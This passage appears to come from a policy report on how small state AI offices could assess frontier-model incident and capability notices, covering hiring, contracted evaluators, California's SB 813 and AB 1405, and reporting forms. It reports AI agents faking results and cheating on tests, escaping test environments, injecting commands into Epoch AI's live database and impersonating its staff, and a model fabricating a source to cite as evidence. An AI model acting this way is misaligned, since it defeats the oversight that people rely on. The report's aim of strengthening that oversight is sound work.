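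| 1 success in 10 simulated attacks on a company's network | The model usually fails, so the danger is low | How long did each attempt last, and has any earlier model succeeded? |

The simulated attack is more alarming than the exam, though an untrained reader would worry most about the exam, which mainly measures textbook knowledge. Attackers can try again, so if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting in at least once. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since the true figure could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

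A specialist would then ask how hard the testers tried. According to IFP, a model's performance increasingly depends on the software and tools around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that brings out its full ability. If the company stopped each attempt after an hour while the model was still making progress, one success in ten is a minimum estimate of the model's success rate. Evaluators also read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Successes need as much scrutiny as failures because a model may have cheated, as agents did on OpenAI's tests.

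The safeguards matter just as much. If the company left its filters on and nine of the 15 failed exercises were refusals, the model solved 25 of the 31 it attempted, or 81%. An attacker who got around the filters would then have a more capable model than the overall score of 25 out of 40 suggests.

The notice also doesn't include a human score for comparison. If experienced professionals solve 24 of the 40 exercises in a day, the model can do roughly what a criminal group could already hire someone to do, but if they solve ten, the model can do something new. The company's threshold doesn't settle this, because each developer sets its own threshold.

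An official with this list of questions could put them to the company in one phone call. Judging the answers takes more experience.

### Paying specialists above the normal scale

The most direct remedy is to hire one or two people who have tested models professionally. IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for each specialist at CAISSI is based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Senior researchers would need higher salaries, which IFP suggests paying through NIST's special posts for senior scientists or through the "excepted service", federal jobs outside the usual competitive hiring rules.

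A state can afford specialists. California's budget request for SB 53 came to $309,000 per post, though some of that was probably for setting up the portal. In New York, where developers' fees fund the office, if ten companies split the cost of two specialists at IFP's rate, each would pay $70,000 a year.

Pay rules and nationality limits can still make hiring difficult, as they have at the EU AI Office. UK AISI has shown that a government can recruit good people if it relaxes both. In a small office, though, one specialist can't be on call every weekend, and a cyber expert may know little about pathogens. If the law defines an incident as narrowly as California's does, few notices may arrive, and a specialist who could be testing models elsewhere will get bored and leave.

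The best candidates will often come from the developers. An office that hires someone from a developer needs rules on shareholdings and on who handles notices from that person's former employer.

### Borrowing staff

A federal agency can lend an employee to another agency and keep paying the salary, which is called a non-reimbursable detail. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also allows temporary staff exchanges between federal agencies, state governments and universities. IFP discusses both as ways to add staff to CAISSI, but CAISSI could use the act to lend a specialist to a state office in Albany or Sacramento. An Energy Department laboratory might be a better lender for a notice about a pathogen or nuclear material, and IFP expects CAISSI to rely on that department and Homeland Security for tests involving these materials.

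IFP calls these arrangements piecemeal and insufficient even for the smaller version of the centre it costed. A two-person state office needs much less, so one borrowed specialist could change what it can do. But the specialist would leave after a year or two, and the office would lose their knowledge unless someone had written it down. CAISSI's own staff shortage is a greater obstacle.

Developers also offer help. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the California hearing in August that the company had launched a programme of credits and hands-on training for state and local governments in June, and that California was one of the first two states to use it, according to the CalMatters transcript. Such training can teach officials what a current model does well, but it is a poor basis for checking Anthropic's own notices, because officials would depend on the company both for the evidence and for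 the standards they use to judge it.

### Hiring evaluators by contract

An office that needs deep expertise only a few times a year could pay an outside organisation to supply it. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives a rough price. METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy (METR, 2026), so the known cost is the $400,000 in computing credits. At IFP's rate, three specialists working full time for the four weeks would cost about $80,000. The total is about $480,000, before the margin a commercial firm would add.

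That price also applies only if the developer cooperates. A contract with a state office doesn't give an evaluator the right to enter a company, run its model or read its logs. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, have both promoted independent evaluators, but the Associated Press pointed out that their companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. This gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending the companies.

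Arnold and Llerena want to remove that dependence. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, they objected that the only people known to have examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They propose a federal body with expert staff and the authority to compel documents and testimony. It could also bring in groups such as METR. They model it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which has subpoena powers when it investigates plane crashes. Arnold has also called for "well-defined government response capabilities" in a statement published by LawAI, the legal research institute where he works.

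METR's proposals, reported by The Decoder, would go further on access by having independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

One national body would suit small offices better than fifty state contracts, because it would have enough work for a full team. The Hugging Face case also supports Arnold and Llerena's argument for compulsion, since OpenAI cooperated and still excluded much of what a regulator would want to know. But the agency they propose would need an act of Congress, while an office can sign a contract now.

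Evaluators can also cause incidents. METR (2026) disclosed that an app written largely by AI had a flaw that switched off its login checks and exposed a system to the internet for several days. An attacker got an agent to reveal a key, then used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. An office that gives a contractor a confidential notice relies on the contractor's security as well as its judgement.

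*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a worse case from October. The evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They tried to insert commands into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory moved them to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Nobody was harmed, though part of the oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave.

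Epoch has proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. An office could write all three into a contract at almost no cost. It should sign the contract before it has a case, because public procurement can take longer than the investigation.

### Making the developer pay

A law can instead require the developer to pay for an investigation or a regular audit, as Illinois does for compliance audits. The state then doesn't need to provide $480,000, and the auditor has legal authority to access the company.

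One objection to developer-paid audits is that an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Neely uses historical examples to argue that markets build safety records before regulators do, but the examples also illustrate this problem. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships, and fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories from 1894 to test electrical devices. They paid for accurate findings because they lost money when a ship sank or a building burned. A developer paying for its own audit, however, may save money if the auditor misses something.

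The office could choose an investigator from a list and bill the developer, much as New York's developers pay for officials they didn't pick. The office would also set the questions, so someone there would need to know enough to write them. That would take days, whereas reading every notice would take a full-time post.

### California's two laws on outside auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills meant to create a supply of independent experts. Their operative dates are years away, and neither law gives Cal OES an expert.

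SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covers "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designating them. The agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

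An organisation can take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must send the agency and the Legislature a report on its methods, governance and funding. The law doesn't require the organisation to tell the state what it found in any particular model.

The California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* describes organisations that can test frontier models, but the enacted text gives them no right of access to a model, and no developer has to hire one.

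According to the bill history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have created a state commission to give agencies technical expertise on AI, which Cal OES lacks. Another version would have given developers a strong incentive to have their models certified by a designated private body. If a certified model was the subject of an injury claim, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. That is fairer to victims, since developers would have been paying for their own legal protection, but it gives companies less reason to buy an assessment.

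McNerney said at the signing that California was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks", according to the California Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. For an office that receives notices, the practical benefit would be a list of vetted contractors, starting in 2028 or later.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws without registering with the same agency. The enacted text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these rules on independence:

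- An auditor can't have a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, though a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count.
- It can't audit its own work.
- It can't assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.

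An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the enacted text, an auditor could accept a job offer from a developer days after approving its controls.

The auditor must list the audit's limits, including any gaps in the auditor's access. An official would find that list very useful, but the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require that the state get a copy. The agency can investigate complaints about auditors and remove them from the register, but registration isn't an endorsement.

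The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final programme may cost less and can charge fees. Even $5 million is about eight times what the governor proposed to spend on receiving and reading notices under SB 53.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara dated 18 September 2026, uses the Hugging Face attack as its main case. Kara notes that the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. He adds that although the EU received a report from OpenAI, it doesn't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

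His seven recommendations differ in how much skill they demand of the office that receives the reports. Applied to the two officials in the invented case, they come out roughly like this:

| Recommendation | What the office would have to judge | Could two non-specialists manage? |
|---|---|---|
| Make reports of near misses compulsory | Which harmless events point to a dangerous one | No |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Whether the behaviour of an unreleased model matters | No |
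| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Which events qualify, and what to investigate | With occasional help |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Little, once a technical body has set a method | Yes |
| Specify the data developers must preserve | Little, once somebody has written the list | Yes |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Whether a report was candid | With occasional help |
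| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | Whether a fix works | No |

Attribution, the ability to trace an agent to the company running it, would help a weak office most. It would have let an official with no technical training call OpenAI on the day Hugging Face announced its break-in.

Near misses are harder for an untrained reader to rank because they lack injuries and damage to compare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts them as incidents, because people can learn as much from an event that could have caused harm as from one that did. Reuters' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in September to disclose incidents even when nobody was harmed. In one of OpenAI's first examples, a model put a source of its own on the internet during development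 and then cited it as evidence. A non-specialist might record this as odd behaviour without asking, as a specialist would, whether the model had learned to fabricate evidence for whoever was checking its work.

Checking repairs is the most demanding task for an office. An untrained official would probably have accepted OpenAI's early July repairs as complete, days before the main attack on Hugging Face.

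If lawmakers require near-miss reports without funding staff to read them, Cal OES would gain little more than a larger archive, though that archive would have some value to the Attorney General or a later investigator. The preservation rules are a better first step for a state that can't fund those staff, because they also protect evidence that someone more capable may need.

### Forms that make the evidence comparable

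A specialist can write the right questions into a form once, and untrained staff can then send it to every developer. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, set out standard contents for compulsory incident reports, meant also to guide voluntary reports and reports from the public. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes a common format for near-miss records that countries could compare. Each record would cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how staff contained it and the effects.

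Both proposals concern events. A notice about a dangerous capability, like the invented one, needs other fields:

- the version of the model, and whether the company plans to release that version
- which filters and refusal training were off during the tests
- the tools, time and number of attempts the model had for each task
- how many failures were refusals, and whether staff checked the successes for cheating
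- the scores of the previous model and of human professionals on the same tasks
- at least one result from a test that a government laboratory also runs

The last field, a score on a shared exercise, is most useful to an office that can't run tests, because companies otherwise choose their own exercises and their scores can't be compared. UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack would be a suitable shared exercise if the institute let developers use it.

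Writing the form might take a specialist a week or two. New York could make the fields compulsory by rule, at least for information after an incident. California could probably require only the four items in its law and invite developers to answer the rest. A company's lawyers could still answer every question accurately but unhelpfully, and two untrained officials may not notice. The form also needs revising as tests change. One written before July 2026, for example, probably wouldn't have had a field for agents leaving each other messages.

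### Sending the notice on the same day

The officials in the invented case could also forward the notice within the hour to a body that can test the model, most likely CAISSI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* makes a similar point about developers, calling for timely notification to "the right sets of actors". Forwarding takes the office almost no work, and it is the only remedy that would get a specialist to read the notice that day.

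Asking CAISI for help with a notice works only if the state office and CAISI have agreed the terms beforehand. The agreement should name someone who answers at weekends, commit CAISI to replying, and state what CAISI may do with the notice. The state's lawyers also need to check which documents the office can share, since California's law is narrower than New York's on this point.

CAISI would still need the developer's consent to test the model. If the company had already given it access, its staff might be able to answer the specialist's questions from their own results. If not, they could at least interpret the three scores and tell the state which one to worry about.

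If the House Science Committee's bill passes, its limits on regulatory use could make CAISSI's reply hard to act on. Officials should therefore also put their questions directly to the company and keep the answers in their own file. They should set a date to call CAISSI back, because it has no legal duty to tell a state what it found.
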